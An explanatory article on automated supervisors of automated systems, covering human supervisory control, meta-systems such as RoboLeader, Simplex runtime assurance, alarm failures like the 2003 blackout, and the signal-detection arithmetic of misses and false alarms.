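# Automated supervisors of automation: how they work, the comparison with a human supervisor, and what user studies show about trust

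## What an automated supervisor of automation is

An automated supervisor is a system that monitors, predicts or controls the performance of another automated system, the supervised system, which does the task. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have also called the supervisor a meta-system. It can be as simple as an alarm or as complex as a software agent that directs a team of robots. The operator is the person who uses both systems and is responsible for the outcome.

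In a vehicle that steers itself, the steering system keeps the vehicle in its lane. Because the steering sometimes fails, a second system compares the vehicle's position with the lane markings and sounds a warning when the vehicle drifts. The driver has little to do while both systems work, but must take the wheel if the steering fails. When there is no warning, the steering may be fine, or it may have failed without the warning system detecting it. A warning may be caused by a real drift or by a fault in the warning system. In *Experimental Investigation of Simultaneous Use of Automation and Alert Systems*, Maehigashi, Miwa and colleagues (2014) used a simulated vehicle to study the general difficulty people have in understanding what is happening and finding the cause when one or both systems can fail.

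### Human supervisory control

The idea of a machine that supervises automation builds on an older theory of how people supervise it. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed this theory of human supervisory control from a problem in space flight. Signals between the ground and a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours, so controllers cannot steer the craft from moment to moment. Sheridan's solution was to divide the control intelligence between the people on the ground and the systems on board, according to *The Human Side of Automation*, an Army overview of air defence (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005).

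The name comes from an analogy with the workplace. A supervisor gives staff general directions, and the staff turn these into detailed actions and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, apply this to a person supervising a computer. In the strict sense of the term, the computer "closes the control loop" by measuring the state of the task through its own sensors, acting, measuring the result and correcting itself. The person sets the starting conditions and adjusts them now and then.

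Sheridan and Hennessy list five things that the person does, and all five apply to the driver of the self-steering vehicle. The driver plans the trip, instructs the system by entering a destination and switching the steering on, monitors the drive and makes small adjustments, intervenes by taking the wheel when necessary, and learns from experience, perhaps that the steering works poorly where lane markings are worn. Monitoring and adjusting repeat at very short intervals. An intervention usually leads back to new instructions, and what the driver learns changes the planning only over a longer period.

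Sheridan (1984) lists six functions rather than five in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*. The added function, between monitoring and intervening, is discovering when the automation has failed or has completed its task. Sheridan's short undated statement *Automation* calls it diagnosing problems. The longer list suits the study of automated supervisors better, since discovering a failure is the job that a warning system takes over from the driver.

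There is a good reason to hand the supervision of automation to another automated system. Bainbridge (1983), in the much-cited *Ironies of Automation*, observed that automation leaves the operator with two tasks: checking that the automatic system is operating correctly, and calling a more experienced operator or taking over when it is not. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates the irony that designers bring in automatic control because it does the job more reliably or more cheaply than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it works.

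People are badly suited to monitoring automation. Vigilance experiments, which go back at least to Mackworth's work in 1950, suggest that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on Bainbridge's paper, quotes the paper's conclusion that people cannot do the basic work of watching for unlikely abnormalities, so an automatic alarm has to do it. As another remedy, some designers require operators to keep a log, but Hawley and colleagues note that an operator can make the entries without attending to what they mean. They also describe automation bias, in which people who rely on automated decisions become less attentive to information that contradicts those decisions.

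Accidents are consistent with this, though they can't isolate the cause. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground (Lee and See, 2004, *Trust in automation*). A second limit is capacity, more than attention. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that a complex, partly autonomous system produces more events than one person can follow at once, and more factors than one person can weigh in a decision, even with all the information available.

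An automated supervisor doesn't lose attention after half an hour, and it can follow many signals at once. But somebody has to notice when the supervisor itself stops working, so the driver now has two machines to check instead of one. Adding a second supervisor to monitor the first wouldn't solve this, because somebody would then have to notice when the second one stopped working.

### Where the term "meta-system" comes from

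Maehigashi and colleagues define a meta-system as "an intelligent supervisory system that monitors, predicts, and controls automation performance" as a human supervisor does. In an automated vehicle, for example, the meta-system monitors performance by comparing the vehicle's position with the lane. It might predict that the steering will not keep the vehicle in its lane through the next bend at its current speed, and it exercises control by slowing the vehicle or steering it back.

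Read literally, the definition requires all three functions. Few systems in experiments perform all three. The system that Maehigashi and colleagues tested only monitored the steering and raised alerts, though they suggest that participants may still have seen it as a meta-system. In the wider sense of "automated supervisor", any one of the three functions is enough, so it is important to know which functions a given system had.

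Maehigashi and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes of the US Army Research Laboratory for the definition. That paper, reprinted in the laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013), describes an agent of roughly this kind, RoboLeader, which coordinates a team of robots on the operator's behalf. RoboLeader could also test an operator's plan by simulating it, as Chen, Barnes and colleagues reported in *RoboLeader* (2010). Chen and Barnes call the agent a "robotic surrogate for the human operator" and also a "subordinate supervisor". The word "meta-system" never appears in their 2012 paper, so the term and its three-part definition seem to be Maehigashi and colleagues' own summary of what such an agent does.

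Along with their definition, Maehigashi and colleagues assume that people build trust in a meta-system much as they build trust in another person. Their citation of Chen and Barnes does not directly support this assumption, because Chen and Barnes asked participants how much they trusted RoboLeader but did not compare the answers with trust in a human supervisor.

The 2014 definition also reverses Sheridan and Hennessy's analogy. They treat the person as the supervisor and compare the computer to a capable member of staff, whereas the definition compares the machine to a supervisor. RoboLeader is a "subordinate supervisor" because, like a foreman, it takes orders from the operator and gives orders to the robots. Sheridan and Hennessy had already allowed for such an arrangement. They describe one computer that deals with the person and others that control the individual tasks, and they add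 that designers can put further levels of computer supervision in between.

"Metasystem" was already a term in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations. Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, used it for the part of an organisation that coordinates and directs its operating units. Valentin Turchin, a Soviet-born physicist and computer scientist, wrote of "metasystem transitions", in which a new level of control forms over a set of existing systems. Neither use requires a human operator or concerns trust, and neither Maehigashi and colleagues nor Chen and Barnes cite Beer or Turchin. The cybernetic and human-factors terms both describe one system that controls others.

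### Four grades of automated supervisor

Automated supervisors differ in how much of the human supervisor's work they take over. Sheridan and Hennessy's description of an ideal supervisory system covers most of these levels. The system gives the person the information needed for a decision, alerts them to conditions such as failures, and suggests possible actions or shows their likely results. Automatic safeguards, which Sheridan and Hennessy discuss separately, take over even more of the work.

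The most basic grade is a status display, such as a dashboard picture of the vehicle's position in the lane. The driver still has to look at the picture and recognise a drift, so the display does little to help with the half-hour limit on attention.

An alarm adds a criterion for failure. Its designers decide how far the vehicle may drift, and the alarm sounds when the vehicle goes beyond that limit. The driver no longer has to watch constantly, but must still find out what has gone wrong and decide what to do.

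An adviser also proposes the correction, for example that the driver should slow down before the next bend. This normally requires prediction. Sheridan and Hennessy argue that an intelligent aid needs an internal model of the system's structure and dynamics, which it can run faster than real time to estimate what would happen if the operator took a given action. The operator can still refuse the advice.

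A layer that can override acts on the supervised system directly. In a car, for example, it brakes or steers back into the lane without waiting for the driver. Nuclear power plants had such safeguards well before anyone spoke of meta-systems. Sheridan and Hennessy explain that in an extreme abnormality, electronic triggers insert boron rods or start high-pressure coolant injection. The human supervisor then takes the follow-up actions, and handles less threatening failures entirely. A simple cut-out that reacts to a single threshold can override without predicting anything, so the four grades do not correspond exactly to the three verbs in the definition.

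The boundary between an adviser and an override falls between levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6, it acts unless the operator vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. The two levels therefore have opposite results when the operator does nothing. If a driver has fallen asleep and the vehicle is drifting, a level 5 supervisor doesn't intervene, while a level 6 supervisor makes its correction, whether or not the correction is right.

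### Trust and error

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A driver who expects a warning system to detect a dangerous drift trusts it in this sense. Lee and See distinguish this attitude from behaviour, which also depends on factors such as workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching a system on. A driver who is busy with something else may rely on a warning system to monitor the lane without trusting it much.

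Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. If the warning system catches nine drifts in ten, a driver who expects it to catch every drift trusts it too much, and one who expects it to catch half trusts it too little. People who trust a system too little can lose part of its benefit, as in the paper mills Lee and See mention, where some operators rejected automated controllers. With an automated supervisor, the driver has to calibrate trust in both the steering and the warning system, and can be right about one and wrong about the other.

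The warning system can make two kinds of error. A miss occurs when the supervised system fails and the supervisor does not report it, as when the vehicle drifts and no warning sounds. A false alarm occurs when the supervisor reports a failure although the supervised system is working properly, as when the warning sounds while the vehicle is in the middle of its lane.

| | The warning sounds | The warning system is silent |
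|---|---|---|
| The steering has failed | Correct alert | Miss |
| The steering is working | False alarm | Correct silence |

The driver can tell which column applies, but must check the road to know which row does. The driver's response therefore has a different name in each column. Compliance means acting when the supervisor raises an alert, such as taking the wheel when the warning sounds. Reliance means not checking for oneself while the supervisor is silent, such as looking away from the road because no warning has sounded. Chen and Barnes, in their Army Research Laboratory paper, draw on work by Joachim Meyer, who argued that false alarms mainly weaken compliance and misses mainly weaken reliance. A driver who hears repeated false alarms learns to ignore warnings, while one who notices an unreported drift learns to watch the lane.

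This use of "reliance" is narrower than Lee and See's, which covers any use of automation, including the decision to switch it on. Findings about reliance in different studies may therefore concern different behaviours.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Relying on a warning system is not complacent in itself, since the system is there to let the driver check less. A driver who glances at the road only now and then may be behaving sensibly if the warning system almost never misses a drift, but is complacent if it misses one in ten and the automated steering fails every week. To show complacency, a researcher therefore needs both evidence that the driver looked away and a standard for how much the driver should have checked. That standard depends on how often each system fails and how much harm a failure would do.

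## How the supervisor monitors, predicts and intervenes

How often an automated supervisor misses a failure or raises a false alarm depends on how it monitors, predicts and intervenes, the three functions that define a meta-system.

| Function | What goes in | What the supervisor computes | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Measured and expected behaviour | The difference between them, compared with a threshold | An alert or silence | Noisy measurements, a wrong expectation, a badly placed threshold |
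| Prediction | The present state, the plan and a model | The states that the plan would lead to | A forecast of success or failure | An inaccurate model, or a forecast that looks too far or not far enough ahead |
| Control | An alert or forecast, and the available responses | The response to use | Advice, a new plan or a direct command | A response that is wrong, late or unnecessary |

### Monitoring

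A self-steering vehicle is expected to stay near the middle of its lane, and a drift of 40 centimetres might trigger a warning. In other systems, the expected value changes over time. Bainbridge gives the example of batch production, where a variable such as temperature has to follow a set course. A reading that is normal at one stage may be a fault at the next, so the monitor needs the expected value for every stage.

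Lowering the threshold reduces misses but produces more false alarms. The best setting depends on the harm each error does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lift. If the sensor misses a person standing between the closing doors, the person may get hurt, whereas after a false alarm people can usually take the stairs, so the designers should accept a fair number of false alarms.

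A monitor can reduce noise by averaging over more measurements, but it then reacts less to sudden changes. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe this trade-off in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. Their supervisor estimates how sharply the path bends from the points around the robot's position. With 30 points on either side, it can underestimate a sudden bend and miss a danger, while with five it follows bends closely but noise triggers needless interventions. They used 30 on the physical robot, accepting some risk of missed dangers to avoid false alarms.

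Even a well-designed threshold can miss a failure while the supervised system is compensating for it. Bainbridge observed that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by correcting for its effects until it can't correct any further. If a tyre slowly loses air, for example, the steering system may turn the wheel a little more each minute to keep the vehicle straight. A monitor that measures only lane position detects nothing until the steering reaches its limit. To detect the fault earlier, it would also have to track the steering corrections.

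### Prediction

A monitor that checks only the present state can detect a problem too late to prevent it. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no brake can prevent the collision. To catch the problem in time, a supervisor has to use a model to predict where the current plan or command will lead from the present state.

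Designers must decide how far ahead the model should predict. A short forecast may leave too little time to respond, while a long one gives errors in the model and measurements more time to grow and can make the supervisor intervene earlier than necessary.

Jäger and colleagues tested several forecast lengths. Their robot's controller issues a command every 0.05 seconds, and they created faults by reversing its steering commands. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the supervisor's model, looking one step ahead was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 metres of its path. The results on the physical robot were very different.

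| Forecast length | Largest distance from the path | Interventions by the supervisor | Violations of the one-metre limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 seconds | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 seconds | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 seconds | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The equations left out wheel slip and motor delays, so the real robot responded more slowly than the model predicted. The longer forecasts compensated by triggering the intervention sooner. But Jäger and colleagues found the right length by trial and error, and 70 interventions without a violation are too few to rule out a failure rate of a few per cent.

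### Control

An automated supervisor can respond to a predicted failure by advising the operator, making a new plan, or replacing the supervised system's command with its own.

Advice takes time to read and check. Bainbridge notes that people act more slowly and less smoothly when they follow advice than when they work out the actions themselves. She also cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer aid, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

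A direct command avoids the delay, but it can do harm even when the forecast is right. Hobbs and colleagues mention a robot physically attached to another machine. A sudden evasive manoeuvre could damage both, so the supervisor needs a further check that blocks the manoeuvre while the two are connected.

### RoboLeader: a supervisor that replans

RoboLeader, the Army agent that coordinates a team of robots, is mainly of the replanning type. In its first version, the robots search a simulated street grid along planned routes while the operator looks for targets in their video feeds. RoboLeader revises the routes when conditions change, and in the first experiment this shortened missions by about 13 per cent.

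The software has three parts, which Chen and colleagues call the interface, the control loops and the path generator. The interface collects data about each robot, including its planned route, the points it has already visited and whether it still works. It also records the position of blocked or important areas and tags any robot that an event affects. There is one control loop each for blocked areas, high-priority areas and disabled vehicles. When a loop finds a robot tagged for its type of event, it chooses the start and end points for a new stretch of route and passes them to the path generator. The loop then joins the new stretch to the rest of the robot's route.

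The path generator builds on A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route. A* extends whichever partial route has the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. Chen and colleagues describe a simpler stepping rule, in which the generator moves from each intersection to the neighbouring one closest to the destination in a straight line.

Suppose the destination is three blocks east and two blocks north. The next intersection to the east is about 2.8 blocks from the destination in a straight line, and the next one to the north is about 3.2, so the route goes east. The generator repeats this until it arrives, and it can circle the destination before finding a way in. The rule needs little computation, but it ignores the distance already covered. It can therefore pick a longer route than full A*, which can return to an earlier partial route when a street proves a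 poor choice.

Each control loop uses the generator differently:

- **Blocked or hostile area.** The loop checks which planned routes pass through the area. For each of these, it picks a point on either side, and the generator finds a path that goes tightly around the area and rejoins the old route. This preserves as much of the original search as possible.
- **High-priority area.** The loop decides which robots to divert and calls the generator twice, once for a path to the area and once for a path from there to the robot's original destination.
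- **Disabled vehicle.** The generator finds a path from the place where the robot stopped to its original destination, for the use of the recovery team.

The new route then goes back to the operator, who can approve or change it. *Roboleader For Reconnaissance By A Team Of Robotic Vehicles* (Snyder, Qu and colleagues, 2010) also describes the output as alternative plans for the operator. RoboLeader is therefore an adviser, and it has some ability to predict because it simulates the operator's own plans.

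Monitoring is the weakest of RoboLeader's three functions. The design assumes full knowledge of the events that affect the robots, and the loops skip any robot without a tag. If a street is blocked but neither the robots nor the intelligence reports reveal it, RoboLeader will not change the route, and the operator will see no sign of a problem.

### Runtime assurance: a supervisor that switches to a backup

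Runtime assurance is a family of methods in which a supervisor checks each command from a controller and replaces the unsafe ones. These methods are for cases where an operator doesn't have time to approve a new route, such as when a vehicle is about to hit a wall.

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation at the University of Illinois, describes it through a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. The idea is to pair a high-performance controller, which may be too complex to verify, with a simpler one that engineers can trust. Hobbs and colleagues divide the design into four parts besides the machine itself:

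- The **primary controller** does the task. It can be a neural network, other complex software or even a person, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- The **monitor** checks the state of the machine and the primary controller's command for an approaching violation.
- The **backup controller** computes a simple, safe response, such as full braking.
- The **decision logic** selects which of the two commands reaches the machine.

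Engineers can then focus their proofs on the monitor, the backup and the decision logic, and don't have to repeat the proofs each time they change the primary controller.

The switching rule rests on the difference between a state that is acceptable now and a state that is safe. The car two feet from the wall is in an acceptable state, because it hasn't hit anything, but not in a safe one. Let A be the set of acceptable states. The safe set, S, contains only those states in A from which the backup can keep the machine in S from then on. If x is the present state and u is the primary controller's command, the supervisor uses a model F to compute the next state:

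x′ = F(x, u)

If x′ is in S, the supervisor lets u through. Otherwise it applies the backup's command.

If the machine starts in S and the model is accurate, the machine never leaves S, whatever the primary controller does. Any command that passes the test leads to another state in S, because that is what the test checks. Any backup command also leads to another state in S, because of how S is defined.

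Hobbs and colleagues apply the rule to a vehicle heading for a wall. Suppose its maximum acceleration and braking are both 1 metre per second squared. At speed v, it needs v²/2 metres to stop, so it is safe if it is at least that far from the wall. Suppose also that the primary controller is faulty and always commands full acceleration. They check the command every 0.1 seconds, but this example uses one-second steps to simplify the arithmetic.

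| Time | Distance and speed now | Distance and speed after one more second of acceleration | Stopping distance from there | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15 m, 2 m/s | 12.5 m, 3 m/s | 4.5 m | Allow |
| 1 s | 12.5 m, 3 m/s | 9 m, 4 m/s | 8 m | Allow |
| 2 s | 9 m, 4 m/s | 4.5 m, 5 m/s | 12.5 m | Brake |
| 3 s | 5.5 m, 3 m/s | 2 m, 4 m/s | 8 m | Brake |

At two seconds the vehicle is still safe, because it can stop one metre from the wall if it brakes from then on. The supervisor brakes at this point because one more second of acceleration would make a collision unavoidable.

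The primary controller then commands acceleration again. The vehicle is at a standstill one metre from the wall, so the command passes the test. The vehicle moves forward, brakes again and ends up touching the wall. This rapid switching, called chatter, can wear out machinery and is unpleasant for passengers. One remedy is to latch the backup, keeping it in control until the machine meets a separate condition for release. Jäger and colleagues return control only when the robot is well inside a region close to its path.

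A supervisor can also reduce abrupt switching by changing the primary controller's command only as much as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues write that filters that work this way eliminate chatter, but Jäger and colleagues argue that small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can still cause it.

For a vehicle and a wall, the safe set can be calculated with one line of algebra. For more complicated machines, computing it in advance may be impractical. The supervisor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre each time it receives a command, and accept the command only if the manoeuvre would avoid every violation and end in a state known to be safe, such as at rest. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. If the backup fails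 to find a new safe manoeuvre, the machine can follow the last one that passed the check. These checks require more computation while the machine is running.

Jäger and colleagues did most of the computation beforehand so that the supervisor could decide quickly. The analysis took about 100 minutes for each version of the backup, but a decision on the robot took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, out of the 50 available. The supervisor could also choose between two backups, a slower one that could recover from more situations and a faster one. In three runs on an urban track with a neural network as the primary controller, the supervisor intervened briefly once per run, not counting interventions at the start and finish, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. These runs show that the arrangement can work, but three are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

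*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending the same design, a Simplex layer, to vehicles and robots that use much larger language and vision models. The paper is a research agenda, so it offers no evidence yet that the layer would work at that scale.

RoboLeader and Simplex take almost opposite approaches. RoboLeader is more capable than the robots it directs, and the operator has to judge whether its plans are good. A Simplex supervisor is usually much simpler than the system it supervises. It checks only whether the next command could lead to a violation, not whether a route is good, and it acts before an operator could respond.

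### A supervisor for a system that is still learning

In both designs, engineers specify in advance what counts as failure. This is harder when the supervised system is still learning, because its behaviour is supposed to change. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (Zhang, Su and Li, 2026) adds a supervisor to a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards. The supervisor checks whether the learning is stable, rather than checking the learner's actions, and slows the learning down when it is unstable.

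The learner constantly predicts how much reward it will receive, and each prediction is somewhat wrong. The supervisor computes the variance of these errors over recent updates and compares it with a running average. It also keeps a variable between 0 and 1 that Zhang and colleagues call "meta-trust", which is distinct from an operator's trust. Meta-trust rises by a small fixed amount if the variance is below the average and falls by a larger fixed amount otherwise. With a rise of 0.05 and a fall of 0.15, for example, it would take three stable updates to offset one unstable update.

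Meta-trust determines the learning rate, which is how far each new experience can change the learner's behaviour. When meta-trust is low, the supervisor may reduce the learning rate but not raise it above its normal value. The supervisor works on a slower timescale than the learner, so it responds to trends rather than every fluctuation. It monitors and controls but doesn't predict, and no operator is involved.

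If the errors become large and stay large, the moving average rises to match them, and meta-trust can recover even though the learner is still performing badly. The supervisor therefore detects a drop in performance more easily than consistently poor performance.

Zhang and colleagues tested the design on 23 saved stages of one learner's training. They disrupted the learning by randomly reversing the signal that marks actions as better or worse than expected, then compared recovery with and without the supervisor. The supervised learner had the better final score in 13 of the 23 cases and recovered more efficiently in 12, about what would be expected by chance. It did best after moderate disruptions, recovering more efficiently in six of eight cases, compared with only four of 11 after mild ones.

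The experiment also departed from the design by having the supervisor reduce the learning rate after a sharp drop in reward instead of a rise in the variance of the prediction errors. The results therefore give little support to the paper's claim of significantly fewer training failures, and they don't directly test the meta-trust rule.

### When the alarm system itself fails

All of these designs depend on the supervisor working. In 1983, Bainbridge asked "who notices when the alarm system is not working properly". The operator is unlikely to notice, because people stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. Making the alarm more reliable may make this worse, because people then have less reason to check it. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

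On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, before a power failure in North America, the alarm software stopped working in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the North American grid reliability council, the operators received no new alarms after 14:14 and did not begin to suspect a fault for more than 90 minutes. In the meantime, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut down. The Register (2004) reported that the operators also discounted phone calls about the worsening state of their grid.

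About 50 million people lost power. The alarm failure was only one of several causes, but the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* notes that the operators took no action that might have contained the outage. *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, the official inquiry by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, found that FirstEnergy had no procedures to ensure its operators knew whether their monitoring tools were working.

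An obvious response is to add what Bainbridge calls "alarms on alarms", but this leads to a regress because every new alarm needs checking too. An extra layer can still make an unnoticed failure much less likely, provided it doesn't tend to fail at the same time as the layer below. Engineers have four usual ways to end the regress at an acceptable level of risk.

One approach is to make the top supervisor simple enough to verify. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on the safety of autonomous vehicles, describes such a monitor as a small "trusted base" on which the safety of the whole system can depend. But a proof applies only to the model it is based on. In tests by Jäger and colleagues, the one-step rule worked in every ideal simulation but let the physical robot stray more than 11 metres from its path.

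The supervisor can also be independent of the system it checks, with its own sensors, computer and power supply. If the steering and the lane warning use the same camera, mud on the lens can disable both. Bainbridge mentions a proposal to show a plant's most important readings on directly wired displays and use software only for the details, so that a computer fault wouldn't hide everything. Independence helps only if people believe the independent source. The phone calls to FirstEnergy didn't depend on its alarm software, but the operators discounted them.

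Self-tests are meant to make a broken supervisor noticeable, in line with Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. Hobbs and colleagues describe "heartbeat" signals, which each component sends at regular intervals while it is running. If the signal stops, another component reports a fault, so a silent failure isn't mistaken for normal operation. They also describe checks that incoming data fall within a reasonable range. But a heartbeat shows only that a program is running, so it would continue even if someone had set the alarm threshold ten times too high.

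The remaining option is to have a person oversee the automated supervisor. In the designs that Hobbs and colleagues review, a human supervisor may turn the automated one off, adjust its sensitivity or start the recovery manoeuvre by hand. Bainbridge doubted that a person could do much more. A computer can make decisions faster than people and take more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and may have no good basis for doing so if the computer was installed because human judgement wasn't good enough.

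A person can discover that an alarm has failed by testing it, without watching it all day. A driver can cross a lane marking on an empty road and listen for the warning, and a control room can trigger a test alarm at the start of every shift. These tests take seconds, so the limits of human attention hardly matter, although the alarm can still fail a minute later. Operators should know that the alarm is a test. Bainbridge warned against adding artificial computer failures to keep operators attentive, because the operators would stop trusting the system.

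## Missed failures and false alarms

When designers lower a supervisor's alarm threshold to reduce misses, it raises more false alarms. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people and machines pick out a signal from noise, lets designers calculate how many more. As Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock explain in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (2000), the theory measures accuracy separately from bias towards one answer, and it applies to a person, a machine or the two together.

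### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose a warning system measures how far a self-steering vehicle is from the middle of its lane. The readings scatter around a low average while the steering works and around a higher one after it fails. The two sets of readings overlap, because wind can push a vehicle with working steering sideways, and a vehicle with failed steering can stay near the middle for a while. No threshold can therefore separate all the failure readings from all the normal ones.

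Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of scatter. The threshold is the reading at which the alarm sounds. If both sets of readings follow bell curves of the same width, engineers can calculate sensitivity from the alarm's record:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of failures that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal readings that set it off. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A supervisor that catches 95 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of normal readings has a d′ of 1.645 − (−1.645), or about 3.3.

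If the designers lower the threshold until the supervisor misses only 1 per cent of failures, z(hit rate) rises to 2.33. Since d′ stays the same, z(false-alarm rate) also rises, to −0.96, which is a false-alarm rate of 17 per cent. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the designers need better information, such as from a second camera or a longer look. Sensitivity falls when the supervisor has to forecast further ahead, as Wickens and Colcombe note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) for alerts that predict conflicts between aircraft.

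The theory usually treats each case as either a failure or not, but some cases fall in between. Two aircraft that pass just outside the minimum distance aren't in conflict, yet many controllers would want to watch them. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a "fuzzy" analysis that counts such an encounter as partly a conflict.

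### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose the steering fails in 1 per cent of checks. In 10,000 checks there are 100 failures and 9,900 normal readings. A supervisor with a 95 per cent hit rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate catches 95 of the failures and raises 495 false alarms. Only 95 of its 590 alerts, or 16 per cent, are true. The false-alarm rate is low, but normal readings outnumber failures by 99 to 1.

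The table shows what happens when the designers move the threshold and leave the sensitivity at 3.3.

| Threshold | Failures missed | False-alarm rate | True alerts in 10,000 checks | False alerts in 10,000 checks | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 17% | 1% | 83 | 99 | 46% |
| Middle | 5% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Low | 1% | 17% | 99 | 1,660 | 6% |

The supervisor's silence is much more reliable than its alerts. At the middle threshold, it is silent in 9,410 checks and misses a failure in only five of them.

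The rarity of failures also affects where designers should set the threshold. The two bell curves have the same height at the middle threshold, but normal checks are 99 times as common as failures, so only one in 100 readings at that point comes from a real failure. An alert there is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. This assumes that the threshold stays where the designers put it, which may not be true of AI systems that check other AI systems.

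People find this arithmetic difficult with percentages. *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a University of Michigan dissertation (Schuler, 2024), describes a 1998 experiment in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians four diagnostic problems. The physicians had to work out the chance that a positive test was right. They succeeded in 10 per cent of cases when they had probabilities and in 46 per cent when they had counts of patients.

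### Two watchers

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed an automated monitor and the person who works with it as one detection system. Suppose a driver without any aid misses 30 per cent of steering failures, and the warning system misses 5 per cent. If the driver acts on every warning, a failure goes unnoticed only when both miss it:

share the pair misses = share the supervisor misses × share of those that the operator also misses

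If the driver keeps checking and is as good at noticing the failures that the warning system misses as any others, both will miss 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5 per cent, of failures. The table shows what happens to 1,000 failures in several cases.

| Case | The warning system misses | The pair misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, and the driver keeps checking | 50 | 15 (1.5%) |
| The driver misses 60% of the failures that the warning system misses | 50 | 30 (3%) |
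| The driver misses all the failures that the warning system misses | 50 | 50 (5%) |
| The driver stops checking while the warning system is silent | 50 | 50 (5%) |
| The driver stops checking and also ignores 30% of true warnings | 50 | 335 (33.5%) |

Errors overlap when the same conditions impair both supervisors. Fog, for example, can hide the lane markings from both the camera and the driver. A designer who multiplies the two miss rates without testing for overlap could predict that both supervisors will miss 1.5 per cent of failures when the actual figure is 5 per cent.

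The driver may also stop checking, as Bainbridge warned. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) discusses this kind of over-reliance, in which an operator fails to react because no alert came.

An operator's miss rate may not stay at 30 per cent, even if they keep checking. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tests a model by Robinson and Sorkin in which people need less evidence to report a failure after an aid gives an alert, and more when it gives no alert. If the model is right, drivers become less likely to notice a failure when the warning system has missed it.

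In the last row of the table, the pair does worse than the driver alone, who would have missed 300 failures. A driver who never looks while the monitor is silent has to act on at least 74 per cent of the true warnings to do as well as a driver without a monitor. Frequent false alarms make the driver less likely to act on that many. Wickens and Colcombe summarise a related result from Sorkin and Woods, that a person with a monitor may outperform the person alone only when the monitor's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

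### How operators respond to alerts and to silence

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance implies that compliance should depend on the share of alerts that are true, and reliance on the share of silences that are correct. In the base-rate example, a sensible operator would therefore doubt the supervisor's alerts and rely almost completely on its silence.

Doubting an alert need not mean ignoring it, since the operator can often check first. Schuler sets out a rule, which Jessie Yang of the University of Michigan proposed, for when checking is worthwhile:

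c / M < p < 1 − c / F

Here p is the share of alerts that are true, and c is the loss from making a check. The rule assumes that a check always reveals the truth. M is the benefit of responding to a real failure instead of missing it, and F is the benefit of leaving a working system alone instead of responding needlessly. The operator should ignore alerts if p is below this range and act on them at once if p is above it. If M and F are equal and c is a quarter of either, the range runs from 25 to 75 per cent, so an operator does best to ignore alerts that are true only 16 per cent of the time. If M is instead 100 times as large as F, and c is still a quarter of F, the lower limit falls to 0.25 per cent and the operator should check every one of those alerts.

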